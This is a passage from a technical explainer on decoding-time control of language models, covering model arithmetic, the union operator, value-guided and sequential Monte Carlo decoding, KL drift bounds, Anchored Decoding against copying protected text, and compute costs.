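log P(x) = (1/F) Σ_i f_i(x) log Q_i(x) + constant, where F = Σ_i f_i(x)

F must be positive and the same for every token, although it can change from one position in the text to the next. All the distributions must cover the same tokens and give each a nonzero probability. If the weights don't add up to the same total for every token, you can change the first term's weight to make up the difference, but this also changes how much the first model counts for each token.

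### Earlier methods as formulas

Many earlier methods turn into one-line formulas. In this table, lower-case m stands for a smaller model and C for a classifier:

| Method | Formula | S |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | M + α(m⁺ − m⁻) | 1 |
| Proxy-tuning | M + α(m_tuned − m_untuned) | 1 |
| Contrastive decoding with a strength setting | (1 + β)M − βm | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | γM_prompt − (γ − 1)M | 1 |
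| FUDGE | M + C | 1 |
| PREADD, away from attribute a | M − sM_a | 1 − s |

The paper lists classifier-free guidance as M + λM_a, which doesn't quite work. With a positive λ, the normalized result is a weighted average of the unprompted and prompted models, so even a huge λ only approaches ordinary prompting. Guidance is meant to go further than prompting, which requires a negative weight on the unprompted model. At γ = 1.5, for example, the formula is 1.5M_prompt − 0.5M.

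The framework also gives the steering strength a meaning as a weight in a minimization problem, so any value is legitimate as long as S stays positive. This answers Dekoninck and colleagues' objection that raising a classifier's probability to a power has no Bayesian justification. The theorem doesn't determine which value to use.

### Adding a classifier

A classifier gives one probability for a whole text, not a distribution over tokens, so it doesn't fit the theorem directly. Dekoninck and colleagues start from a natural goal, which is to minimize the average of −log C over the tokens that P might choose. They define Q_C as the distribution proportional to the classifier's score for each token, and prove that the goal is the same, up to a constant, as minimizing

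KL(P‖Q_C) − KL(P‖U)

where U gives every token equal probability. A term λC therefore brings in one weight of λ and one of −λ. These cancel in the normalizing factor, so a classifier adds λ log C to the top of the fraction and nothing to S.

To save time, the software runs the classifier only on the k most likely tokens and gives all the others the classifier's score for the text so far. The examples in the paper's code library, *language model arithmetic*, use k = 50. Unlike FUDGE, which discards the tokens it doesn't score, this approximation keeps them, so you can still use any sampling method.

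A negative weight steers away from whatever the classifier detects. In one example, GPT-2 XL minus four times a detector of GPT-2 text produced a chattier passage about television shows. But the added term, −4 log C, where C is the detector's score, responds most to changes in scores that are already low. Lowering C from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies a token's odds by 16, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies them by less than 1.5. If you want the biggest correction where the detector is almost certain, adding 4 log(1 − C) is better, since lowering C from 0.99 to 0.90 then multiplies the odds by 10,000.

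### The union operator

A linear formula has trouble introducing words that one of its models considers very unlikely. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 under one prompt and 0.3 under another, the equal-weight average of the logs gives it about 0.0055 before rescaling. The union operator takes the larger of the two values for each token:

union(Q_1, Q_2) = max(log Q_1, log Q_2)

This keeps the token at 0.3 before rescaling and at no less than 0.15 afterwards, because the larger values can't add up to more than 2. The operator fits the theorem because Q_1 gets a weight of 1 on the tokens it rates higher and 0 elsewhere, Q_2 gets the reverse, and the weights add up to 1 for every token. Swapping the two sets of weights gives an intersection operator, which takes the smaller value. The union's probabilities are always within a factor of two of the plain average of the two models' probabilities,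 so you can think of the union as roughly a mixture of the two models.

Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate this by asking Llama 2 13B Chat what a UFO is. Prompted to be both an alien and a human, the model talked only like an alien. Adding the log-probabilities from an alien prompt and a human prompt gave a mostly human answer. With the union operator, the model greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned beings from its own numbered version of Earth. These are single samples, but they match what the arithmetic predicts.

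The union is most useful when subtracted. The formula M − s × union(M_toxic, M) lowers the scores of only those tokens that a toxic prompt makes more likely. For all other tokens, the union equals M, so their scores are unchanged after normalization.

### What a printed strength means

The normalizing factor doesn't appear in a formula as people write it, so the strengths printed in different formulas aren't comparable. Take M − sM_toxic, the model arithmetic version of the method of Pei and colleagues, which subtracts the effect of an unwanted prefix. The weights sum to 1 − s, so the actual score is

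(log M − s log M_toxic)/(1 − s) = log M + [s/(1 − s)] (log M − log M_toxic)

The number that counts is s/(1 − s), which grows very quickly as s approaches 1:

| Printed s | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective strength s/(1 − s) | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 24 | 99 |

The same conversion applies to the union formula, except that the correction affects only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely. The paper compares PREADD at 0.6 with the union at 0.96. Here is what these settings do to the log-probabilities of two tokens, before rescaling:

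| Plain prompt | Toxic prompt | Change with PREADD, s = 0.6 | Change with union, s = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −1.04 | −16.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.65 | 0 |

PREADD cuts the first token to about a third of its probability and multiplies the second by 5.2. The union leaves the second unchanged and effectively bans the first, dividing its probability by about 17 million. Even a token that the toxic prompt makes only 10% more likely becomes 10 times less likely at s = 0.96 and about 12,500 times less likely at s = 0.99.

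This explains why the union can be used at such high strengths. A strong prompt contrast can make nonsense tokens likely if they happen to be rarer under the toxic prompt. The union never raises a token's probability except through rescaling, so it acts partly like a plausibility mask.

Adding a positive term for a prompt to M has a weaker effect than using the prompt alone. M + M_formal, for example, is halfway between the base model and the formal prompt, because S is 2. When asked about pancakes, Llama 2 with the prompt "You are an angry chef" called the user a "puny mortal", while M + 2M_angry chef produced only a mild boast about decades of experience. Going beyond the prompt requires a formula like 2M_formal − M, which gave an answer about pandas with "Certainly, user" and the animal's Latin name.

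Adding a term also changes the effect of all the others. One example in the code library starts with M_child − 0.6M_adult, for a fairy tale told by a child. S is 0.4, so the adult prompt has an effective weight of −1.5. The next example adds 2 × union(M_child, M_magic) to bring in magic. This raises S to 2.4, and the adult prompt's effective weight shrinks to −0.25, although its coefficient is still −0.6. A classifier added with a weight of 1 would have an effective weight of 2.5 in the first formula and only 0.42 in the second.

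You can avoid this by adding differences, as DExperts does. The weights in λ(M_magic − M_child) sum to zero, so S doesn't change and every other term keeps its strength.

### Replying to toxic messages

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the formulas on 2,000 toxic messages from /pol/, a political forum on the website 4chan. Each message became one person's line in a conversation, and the model wrote a reply of up to about 32 tokens. For M_toxic, they put a sentence in front saying that the conversation was threatening or sexually explicit, full of stereotypes and profane. The table gives the average toxicity score from Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 1, with perplexity in brackets:

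| Formula | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 (13.5) | 0.264 (22.9) | 0.269 (19.8) |
| FUDGE | 0.234 (14.7) | 0.212 (24.4) | 0.241 (20.6) |
| PREADD, s = 0.6 | 0.208 (12.7) | 0.183 (32.4) | 0.190 (23.1) |
| Union, s = 0.96 | 0.201 (11.1) | 0.170 (22.9) | 0.193 (19.7) |
| Union, s = 0.99 | 0.186 (12.1) | 0.171 (26.2) | 0.188 (24.2) |
| Union, s = 0.96, plus 0.04C | 0.172 (11.4) | 0.148 (23.9) | 0.174 (20.3) |
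| Union, s = 0.99, plus 0.01C | 0.162 (12.9) | 0.150 (28.0) | 0.174 (24.8) |

In these formulas, the classifier's weight is equal to S, which is 0.04 or 0.01. Dividing by S gives an effective weight of 1, the same as in FUDGE.

At s = 0.96, the union reduced toxicity about as much as PREADD, slightly more on two models and slightly less on the third. Adding the classifier helped more. On Llama, it lowered toxicity by 0.029, compared with 0.007 for switching from PREADD to the union. The paper has no test of PREADD with the same classifier, so most of the best formula's advantage might remain without the union. The classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's comments, so Perspective may slightly overstate how much it reduces toxicity, as with DExperts.

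The union's clearer advantage is in perplexity, which is measured with the unsteered model M. On Llama, the union's replies had lower perplexity than M's own, but this doesn't mean that they were better written. Suppose M gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Text sampled from M then has a perplexity of 2.80. If steering removes the third token, the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the perplexity falls to 2.42 because the model has fewer options. The union at s = 0.96 probably does this a lot, since the two prompts give rare tokens slightly different probabilities more or less at random, and the formula nearly eliminates those that are more likely under the toxic prompt. Lowering the sampling temperature would also reduce perplexity.

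Dekoninck and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two replies was better, considering both toxicity and relevance, and shuffled the order to prevent bias toward the first reply. On Llama, GPT-4 chose the union's reply 40% of the time and PREADD's 38% of the time, a gap of only about one standard error if it judged all 2,000 pairs. The union's lead was clearer on Pythia (41% to 33%) and MPT (41% to 32%).

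Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, repeated the toxicity test with the same formulas as baselines for their own method. The union had lower toxicity than PREADD on Llama 2 7B (0.199 against 0.215) and slightly higher toxicity on Pythia (0.179 against 0.176) and MPT (0.204 against 0.200). Its perplexity was lower on all three models, most clearly on Pythia (22.7 against 32.9). Both sets of results suggest that the union removes roughly as much toxicity as PREADD while departing less from what the base model would write.

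### Continuing a review in the opposite tone

The paper's second test took the first 32 tokens of 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and had the models continue each opening with the opposite sentiment. For the negative openings, the union formula was M_pos − 0.96 × union(M_neg, M_pos), and PREADD was M_pos − 0.6 × M_neg.

A sentiment classifier scored the union higher than PREADD in three of the six combinations of model and direction, and lower in the other three. GPT-4 preferred the union in all six, by about five percentage points on average. The paper's claim that the union is significantly better than all the baselines is too strong for the sentiment classifier's results. With a classifier term added, the formula beat PREADD on every model in both directions, and GPT-4's average preference for it grew to 12 points. The formula used a different classifier from the one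 that scored the text, so this result is harder to attribute to shared quirks.

### Turning several attributes up and down

Toxicity and sentiment each involve one attribute. To test control over several at once, Dekoninck and colleagues built two longer formulas and had Llama 2 13B Chat complete 1,000 tasks from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The first formula was

λ₁M_happy + λ₂M_simple + λ₃ union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ₃)M_helpful

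The second combined a helpful prompt with terms for formality, educational content and simplicity, using a classifier for the educational term. They varied one weight at a time and left the others at 1.

For every attribute except sports, the measured amount rose smoothly and almost linearly with the weight. The paper presents this as a natural result of working linearly with logits. But by the odds rule, equal steps in a logit don't give equal steps in probability, so the near-linear trend is specific to these prompts and this range of weights, and may not hold elsewhere.

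The sports curve barely moved at first, then climbed steeply past the level the sports prompt reached on its own. The jump came when the relative strength, λ₃ divided by the sum of the weights, passed 1.0. The paper attributes the jump to the weight on M_helpful, 1 − λ₃, which it says turns negative at this point and starts pushing the output away from ordinary answers. However, the weights in this formula sum to 3, so 1 − λ₃ turns negative at a relative strength of 0.33.

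Rewriting the last two terms suggests a better explanation. Together they equal

M_helpful + λ₃ max(0, M_sports − M_helpful)

After the division by 3, the formula multiplies the probability of a word that the sports prompt makes more likely by (P_sports/P_helpful)^(λ₃/3), where the exponent is the relative strength. Sports words start out very rare in an answer about soup, for example, and an exponent below 1.0 boosts them less than the sports prompt would by itself. An exponent above 1.0 boosts them more. At λ₃ = 6, which gives an exponent of 2, the model described chicken soup as having "the flavor of a slam dunk". Once one sports word appears, another also becomes more likely, as in ordinary generation.

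The control reduced fluency only slightly. The highest perplexity for any formula was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the plain prompts. The exception was the educational classifier at a weight of 12, which sometimes replaced words with nonexistent ones.

The paper's measurements limit what we can conclude from the curves. It measured simplicity only by average word length. The educational score came from the same classifier that steered the text, so some of that curve may reflect text that exploits the classifier. The curves are also averages over 1,000 tasks, which could hide large differences between answers. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the range, calibration and consistency of control separately, but applies this to prompting and to changes in the model's internal activations,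 not to formulas.

### When terms interfere with each other

The experiment varied one weight at a time, so it gives little evidence about how attributes interact. A prompt usually changes more than one attribute of the output. The "simple" prompt asks for very short language, as if the user were five. With a weight of −1 on that prompt, one sample answer refused to describe the taste of soup, saying that a machine can't taste. Moving the model away from childish language had apparently also moved it toward a formal disclaimer.

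Yang and colleagues mainly criticize linear formulas because their terms can partly cancel each other. If one term steers toward a formal answer and another toward a child's tone, the second also makes the text less formal. Their method instead gives each term a coefficient that depends on how likely the token is. They tested it with two conflicting prompts, one for a very positive review and the other for non-toxic text with a slightly negative tone. The average positivity score was 0.533 for the linear formula, 0.442 for the union and 0.556 for their method.

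Overlap may not have been the problem, though. As the relative strength of the conflicting prompt rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the linear formula's score stayed between 0.525 and 0.543 with no trend. If the conflict were hurting the score much, a tenfold increase should have lowered it.

Their method also had a much lower perplexity, 6.6 against 15.5 for the linear formula. In the version they ran, the coefficient on a token's log-probability rises from about 2.4 for a near-certain token to 3 for a very unlikely one. This penalizes unlikely tokens more than a constant coefficient would, much like lowering the temperature. This sharpening could explain some of the improvement in both scores.

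For now, the practical way to deal with interference is trial and error. Adding terms one at a time as differences makes it easier to see which one caused a problem.

### Learning the weights from examples

Choosing weights by hand becomes tedious with more than two or three terms, and people can't always describe what they like. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, work out the weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers. The formula adds several prompt contrasts, computed on a small model, to the logits of a larger one:

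z = z_large + (1/β) Σ_i p_i (z_i − z_base)

Here z_i are the small model's logits with a prompt such as "You are an emotional AI assistant", z_base are its logits with a neutral prompt, p_i is the weight for that attribute, and a lower β means stronger steering.

To weight each attribute, Drift takes how much the attribute's prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and subtracts how much it raises that of the rejected one. Suppose a "concise" prompt raises the preferred answer by 3 and the rejected one by 1, while an "emotional" prompt raises them by 1 and 2. The differences are 2 and −1. Scaling them so that their squares sum to 1 gives weights of 0.89 for concise and −0.45 for emotional. With more pairs, Drift adds up the differences before scaling, so it needs no training. However, an attribute can get a large weight just because its prompt changes probabilities a lot,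 even if the user's preference for it is inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues started with about 40 attributes and kept the seven with the largest weights. With 100 pairs per persona, the steered answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its unsteered ones 61% of the time according to a reward model and 63% according to GPT. Choosing the best of ten unsteered answers, using a reward model trained on the same pairs, won only 53% and 54% of the time.

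These were synthetic personas whose preferences GPT-4 had supplied. Kim and colleagues predicted the choices of six real users and gave sample outputs, but didn't ask the users to rate new answers. Steering also made the model less certain of its next token, raising the average entropy from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, so Kim and colleagues recommend combining it with top-p or top-k sampling.

*EXACT* (2026) also learns a user's attributes from a few labelled pairs, but selects the relevant ones separately for each query. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines several tuned models according to how much the user cares about each goal, and allows divergences other than KL.

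### Prompts the model can follow, and models from 2023

Each attribute in a formula needs a prompt that the model responds to, a suitable classifier or a tuned model. Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on GPT-2 models, using lower strengths for both the union and PREADD. On the two smallest models, the union did no better than FUDGE, because a toxic prompt has little effect on such weak models. Adding a classifier to the union gave the lowest toxicity at every size.

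Current models follow prompts far better than GPT-2 did, which should help formulas built from prompts but also makes a plain prompt a stronger alternative. The paper defines a prompt that asks for non-toxic text, but the main toxicity comparison covers only the unsteered model and the steering methods, not a plain prompt. All the models in the paper date from 2023 or earlier, and the /pol/ and film review tests used models without chat tuning.

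The size of the gains is also uncertain, because control methods often do worse in outside tests. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran the same tests on 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, and used several classifiers to score them. Most scored lower than in their original papers. The study didn't include model arithmetic, whose paper appeared in late November 2023, after Lorandi and Belz had searched for systems in early September.

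## What token-by-token corrections can and cannot guarantee

Nearly all the methods so far steer one token at a time, but the goal is usually a property of the whole text. Steering each token doesn't always give the same result as sampling whole texts from the base model and keeping those with that property.

### Good texts in the wrong proportions

Suppose the base model starts a text with A or B, with equal probability, and then writes an ending. The ending is good with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If you sample many texts, 45% are good and start with A, and 5% are good and start with B. So A starts 90% of the good texts.

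A filter that blocks bad endings has nothing to block at the first token, so B starts 50% of the texts instead of 10%. Every text ends well, but the filter forces those that start with B into endings that the base model would rarely write after B.

The error comes from rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. After A, the filter removes 10% of the probability and divides the rest by 0.9. After B, it removes 90% and divides the rest by 0.1. These divisions remove the information that B was a poor start. Prompt contrasts, tuning differences and model arithmetic also rescale at every token, so they generally don't sample from the distribution their formulas would define over whole texts either.

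An offset that accounts for how the text may continue fixes the problem. Raising A's logit by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, makes 90% of the texts start with A. FUDGE's classifier is an early attempt to estimate such offsets.

### The ideal distribution and its value function

A reward r(y), which gives each finished text y a score, is more general than a yes-or-no attribute. With p as the base distribution, the ideal is the one that fine-tuning with a KL penalty of β aims for:

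q*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

A smaller β means stronger steering. To sample from q* one token at a time, you need the value of each partial text:

V(so far) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β) | so far]

E averages over the ways the base model might finish the text. Adding V(so far + next)/β to each token's logit then gives exactly q*. The softmax at each step divides by exp(V(so far)/β), the same factor the previous step multiplied by. These factors cancel across the text, leaving p(y) exp(r(y)/β) divided by a constant.

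Computing V exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation, so methods estimate it. Many estimate the plain expected reward instead, which can be very different. Here are the results for the example, with a reward of 1 for a good ending, 0 for a bad one, and β = 0.1:

| First-token offset based on | Value after A | Value after B | Texts starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 50% |
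| Exact value | 0.99 | 0.77 | 90% |
| Expected reward | 0.90 | 0.10 | 99.97% |

The expected reward assumes that the base model will finish the text without steering, so B appears to have almost no chance of a high reward. The exact value accounts for later steering, which can still lead B to a high reward, and for how far that steering departs from the base model. The two agree when steering is weak, but when it is strong, using the expected reward overcorrects.

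### Estimating the value of a partial text

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, train a small GPT-2 model to predict a text's final score, between 0 and 1, from each of its prefixes. At each step, the method scores the k most probable tokens and adds a multiple of each token's predicted reward to its logit. With the multiplier of 100 they use for toxicity, a difference of 0.02 in predicted reward changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 7.4.

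In tests on GPT-2 Large, steering with k = 20 reduced the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of each prompt from an average of 0.384 to 0.148. DExperts reached 0.201, and the best method that retrained the model reached 0.196. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7, compared with 32.4 for DExperts. The perplexity comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because sampling from just 20 tokens lowers perplexity by itself. With k = 50, the new method's perplexity was 19.0 at almost the same toxicity.

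The reward model learned from human-written comments, so it estimates how a text would turn out if a person finished it, which may differ from how the base model would finish it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, show that training on the base model's own texts removes this mismatch. Under certain technical conditions, FUDGE's training procedure then has the same solutions as fitting the expected reward directly.

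Mudgal and colleagues' own procedure, CD-Q, can learn from existing responses. The expected reward of a partial text equals the average expected reward after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q trains its estimates of expected reward to satisfy this rule and to match the actual reward when the text ends. Mudgal and colleagues note that their one-token-at-a-time objective is more restrictive than the whole-text objective of ordinary preference tuning.

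They also use the estimates to choose between blocks of text. The base model generates K candidate blocks, the method keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, and the process repeats. This matched the reward of best-of-K sampling on whole responses while using a K up to ten times smaller.

GenARM (2024) uses a language model as its reward model. A text's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model, and training raises that sum for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. One forward pass gives a log-probability for every possible next token, and the decoder adds these values, divided by β, to the base model's logits. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GenARM did better than earlier reward-guided decoding methods and about as well as direct preference optimization, a fine-tuning method. A 7B reward model could also steer a 70B base model.

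GenARM's offsets can produce any target distribution, but fitting the preferences perfectly doesn't guarantee the right offsets. In the A and B example, the two good texts have equal rewards, and so do the two bad ones. A reward model that fits these rewards exactly gives A and B the same probability, so it doesn't correct the first token. The fit doesn't depend on how likely the base model is to write each ending.

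### Reweighting partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo methods correct such errors by steering many partial texts at once and giving each a weight. With V̂ as the estimated value, a typical procedure is:

1. Start N copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each copy with a token from its steered distribution.
3. Multiply each weight by Σ_x p(x | so far) exp(V̂(so far + x)/β), divided by exp(V̂(so far)/β).
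4. If a few texts hold most of the weight, draw N new texts from the current set in proportion to weight, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.
5. When all the texts are complete, pick one in proportion to weight.

Step 3 restores the information that rescaling erased. With the ending filter, a text that starts with A gets a weight of 0.9 and one that starts with B gets 0.1. Out of 1,000 texts, about 500 start with each letter, so their total weights are about 450 and 50, and the final text has about a 90% chance of starting with A. If V̂ were exact, the factor in step 3 would be the same for every text, so step 3 would change nothing.

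As N grows, the result approaches the ideal distribution even if V̂ is poor, provided that V̂ equals the true reward for finished texts and the steering leaves nonzero probability on every token possible under the ideal distribution. This isn't guaranteed for small N. If a bad start doesn't lower V̂ until the end, one or two texts may hold nearly all the weight, and resampling then fills the set with copies of them. The method also can't fix a flawed reward, because it only brings the samples closer to the distribution that the reward defines.

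*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the technique to combinations of models, where multiplying next-token probabilities has the same problem. The block search of Mudgal and colleagues resembles this technique but always keeps the top-scoring block, so it favours high reward over sampling outputs in the right proportions.

### Which distributions steering can reach

Freely chosen logit offsets can turn a model's distribution p into any distribution q that gives every token a positive probability, but the right offsets are difficult to find. The offset for each possible next token is log q(next | so far) − log p(next | so far). Adding it at every step reproduces q for whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

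Adding a vector just before the output layer is more limited. Entesari and colleagues state without proof that their method, MISVO, can reach only a restricted family of distributions, which generally doesn't include the ideal one. This is because each token's offset is the dot product of the steering vector with that token's own vector, so in a typical model a few thousand numbers determine the offsets of over 100,000 tokens.

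Suppose the vector for "warm" were exactly halfway between those for "hot" and "cold". Any steering vector would then change the logit of "warm" by the average of its changes to the other two, so it could never raise "warm" more than both of them, although a free logit offset could.

MISVO ties each vector to a position, which restricts the family further. A method that computed a new vector for each context would avoid this restriction but would still have the restriction on offsets.

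Maximizing the reward minus a KL penalty finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence to the ideal distribution. MISVO only approximates that penalty, so it can't guarantee that the text stays close to the base model.

### KL divergences add up

A limit on every token does guarantee something about the whole text. If q is the steered distribution and p the base distribution, then

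KL(q‖p) = Σ_t E[KL(q(next | so far)‖p(next | so far))]

Here t runs over the positions in the text, and the average is over partial texts that the steered model writes. The formula holds because the log of a product is a sum. If the divergence is at most k at every step, a text of T tokens can't drift by more than kT in total. For the A and B example, the drift is:

| Method | First token | Ending | Total |
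|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and keeping good texts | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Filtering the ending | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

Both methods always produce good texts, but the filter drifts 1.7 times as far from the base model. The other method's total drift is 0.693, or log 2, because half of the unsteered texts are good. No method that always produces good texts can drift less. For an attribute that appears in one text in a thousand, the minimum is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A tight limit on drift therefore limits how reliably a method can produce a rare attribute.

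The same sum applies to blocks of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues bound the drift from picking the best of K candidate blocks by log K − (K − 1)/K per block. With four candidates, the bound is 0.64 per block, or about 2.5 for a response of four blocks. Picking the best of 33 whole responses has about the same bound.

The average has to be over the steered model's own texts. Entesari and colleagues measured a divergence of 47.5 for MISVO on texts from the unsteered model, so their figure misses some of the drift that occurs when steering leads the text into new contexts.

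### Anchored Decoding: spending a budget

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) limits how much protected text a model copies from its training data. It pairs a "risky" model, which may have memorized protected books, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method follows the risky model as closely as it can while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget.

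At each token, it looks for the distribution q that minimizes KL(q‖p_risky) while keeping KL(q‖p_safe) within the current budget. The solution has the same form as in model arithmetic:

log q = w log p_risky + (1 − w) log p_safe + constant

The difference is that a solver chooses w afresh for every token:

1. Run both models on the text so far.
2. Compute the budget, k_t = max(0, k(t + 1) − spent − debt), where t starts at 0, "spent" is the total divergence at earlier steps, and "debt" is a deduction based on the prompt.
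3. If the budget is zero, use the safe model's distribution. If KL(p_risky‖p_safe) is within the budget, use the risky model's.
4. Otherwise, search for the w that uses exactly the available budget.
5. Sample a token and add the divergence to the amount spent.

Suppose the risky model has memorized a passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.98, while the safe model gives it 0.02. Treating all the other words as one alternative, the result depends on the budget as follows:

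| Available budget | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3.74 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the memorized word | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Unused budget carries over, so steps where the models agree leave more budget for steps where they disagree. This worked better than giving every token the same fixed budget or making the whole budget available from the start. The method imposes the debt because copying tends to begin early in a response. To compute it, the method averages the increase in log-probability from the safe model to the risky one over the five prompt tokens where that increase is largest. A prompt from a memorized novel gets a large debt, so the safe model may write the first few words alone.

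The total drift from the safe model can't exceed k times the maximum length. The solver runs after temperature and repetition penalties are applied, so the guarantee covers the distribution the sampler uses.

### How much copying it prevents

He, Hayase and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma, a safe 1.8B model they trained themselves. They asked for continuations of up to 200 tokens for passages from 16 protected novels. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. They measured factual accuracy as the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported.

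| Setting | Longest copied run, average words | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9.4% |
| k = 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.52 | 24.1% |
| k = 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48.3% |
| k = 3 | 2.2 | 4.01 | 52.7% |
| k = 5 | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53.3% |
| k = 15 | 9.9 | 4.02 | 53.6% |
| Risky model | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52.0% |

At k = 1.5, the combined model copied almost as rarely as the safe model and kept most of the risky model's text quality. At the same setting, it solved 48.8% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 50.6% for the risky model and 1.8% for the safe one.

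The paper compares methods at settings that close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. At these settings, Anchored Decoding scored at best 4.02 for fluency and 53% for accuracy. The strongest competitor, which takes the probabilities of common words from the small model, scored 3.77 and 44%. Anchored Decoding's scores match those of its k = 5 setting, where 5.6% of continuations still overlapped heavily with the original, compared with 27.3% for the risky model.

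### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits distance from the safe model, but the permitted distance can be large. Copying a token with certainty uses −log p_safe of the budget, which is about 3 if the safe model gives the token a probability of 0.05. Copying a passage of 200 such tokens uses 600. At k = 5 the total budget is 1,000, so the guarantee doesn't rule out copying the whole passage. The low rate of copying at that setting is an experimental result, probably due largely to the small budget at the start, which stops the copying of many passages early on.

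Even at k = 1.5, the method can save enough budget on earlier tokens to copy later ones. Ignoring the debt, if the models agree on the first 20 tokens and the method then copies 20 tokens that use 3 units each, it uses exactly the 60 units available by then. When the prompt was the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* and k was 15, the method stayed within its budget but still copied the novel's next 15 words before departing from it, just as the risky model did.

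The KL version also limits only an average over tokens, so a single token can become far more likely than under the safe model. He, Hayase and colleagues offer a stricter version that caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times its probability under the safe model. This stricter version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

The method's protection depends on what the safe model has learned, which may include famous quotations from openly licensed blogs and forums. The method also isn't designed for protected text that a user pastes into the prompt. Copying a plot or characters in new words is a separate problem, although a small test found that the method reduced the reuse of character names. The paper warns against drawing legal conclusions from the guarantee.

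A large divergence between the models may also reflect an obscure fact that only the risky model has learned, rather than copying. In the biography test, as the budget grew, accuracy recovered more slowly for little-known people than for famous ones. A more capable safe model should reduce this loss of accuracy.

Solving the problem one token at a time also doesn't make the best use of the budget over the whole text. The method can use much of the budget on an early word and have too little left for a later one that matters more, though total drift still stays within the limit.

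The same solver could limit how far other steering methods move the text from the base model. The base model would replace the safe model, and the steered distribution would replace the risky one. The solver would apply the steering at full strength when it fits the budget and weaken it when it doesn't. This wouldn't ensure that the text has the desired attribute.

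## Running time, vocabularies and access to logits

### Counting the work

Steering can add almost nothing to the time per token or multiply it by 50. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so you can estimate the extra work by adding up the parameters of the added models. Steering a 70B model with a pair of 7B models adds 20% to the work, while steering a 13B model with the same pair more than doubles it. Contrasting two prompts on a model of any size roughly doubles the work, depending on the length of the prompts.

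He, Hayase and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 3.1 70B with two H200 GPUs. Adding their 1.8B safe model increases computation by only 2.6%, but Anchored Decoding was about 10% slower than the 70B model alone, and two other methods that combine the same models were about 30% slower. They attribute the difference to moving data and synchronizing the two models. A prompt contrast on the 70B model took 2.0 times as long as running the model alone.

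The slowdowns below come from different papers and machines, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Work per token | Caches | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | One pass of the base model | 1 | – |
| Focus vectors | One pass, after training the vectors | 1 | – |
| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | One pass, plus the output layer at several depths | 1 | – |
| FUDGE | One pass, plus a small classifier on 200 candidates | 1, plus the classifier's state | – |
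| GeDi | One pass, plus two of a small model | 3 | 1.6× |
| PPLM | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes, plus a final forward pass | 1, altered at each token | 52× |
| Prompt contrast | Two passes of the base model | 2 | 2.0× |
| Large model with one small model | One pass of each | 2 | 1.1× to 1.3× |
| Tuning difference | One large pass, two small ones | 3 | – |
| Model arithmetic, four prompts | Four passes of the base model | 4 | 3.9× |

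Each prompt needs its own key-value cache, even when they all run on the same model. For Llama 2 13B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 0.8 MB per token, so a 2,000-token text needs 1.6 GB with one prompt and 6.6 GB with four.

The 3.9 in the last row suggests that the passes ran one after another. With a single user, a GPU spends much of its time reading the weights from memory. If the four prompts run as one batch, the GPU reads the weights once for all of them, so the batch should take less than four times as long as one prompt. A busy server gains less from this because it already fills its batches with other users' requests.

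### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling also takes advantage of the fact that a GPU can process several tokens in about the time it needs for one. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them together:

1. The draft model writes several tokens. Call its probability for each one q.
2. The large model reads them in one pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
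3. From left to right, keep each token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection, discard the remaining guesses and draw a replacement in proportion to p − q, counting only tokens for which this is positive.
5. If every guess passes, draw one extra token from the large model's last distribution.

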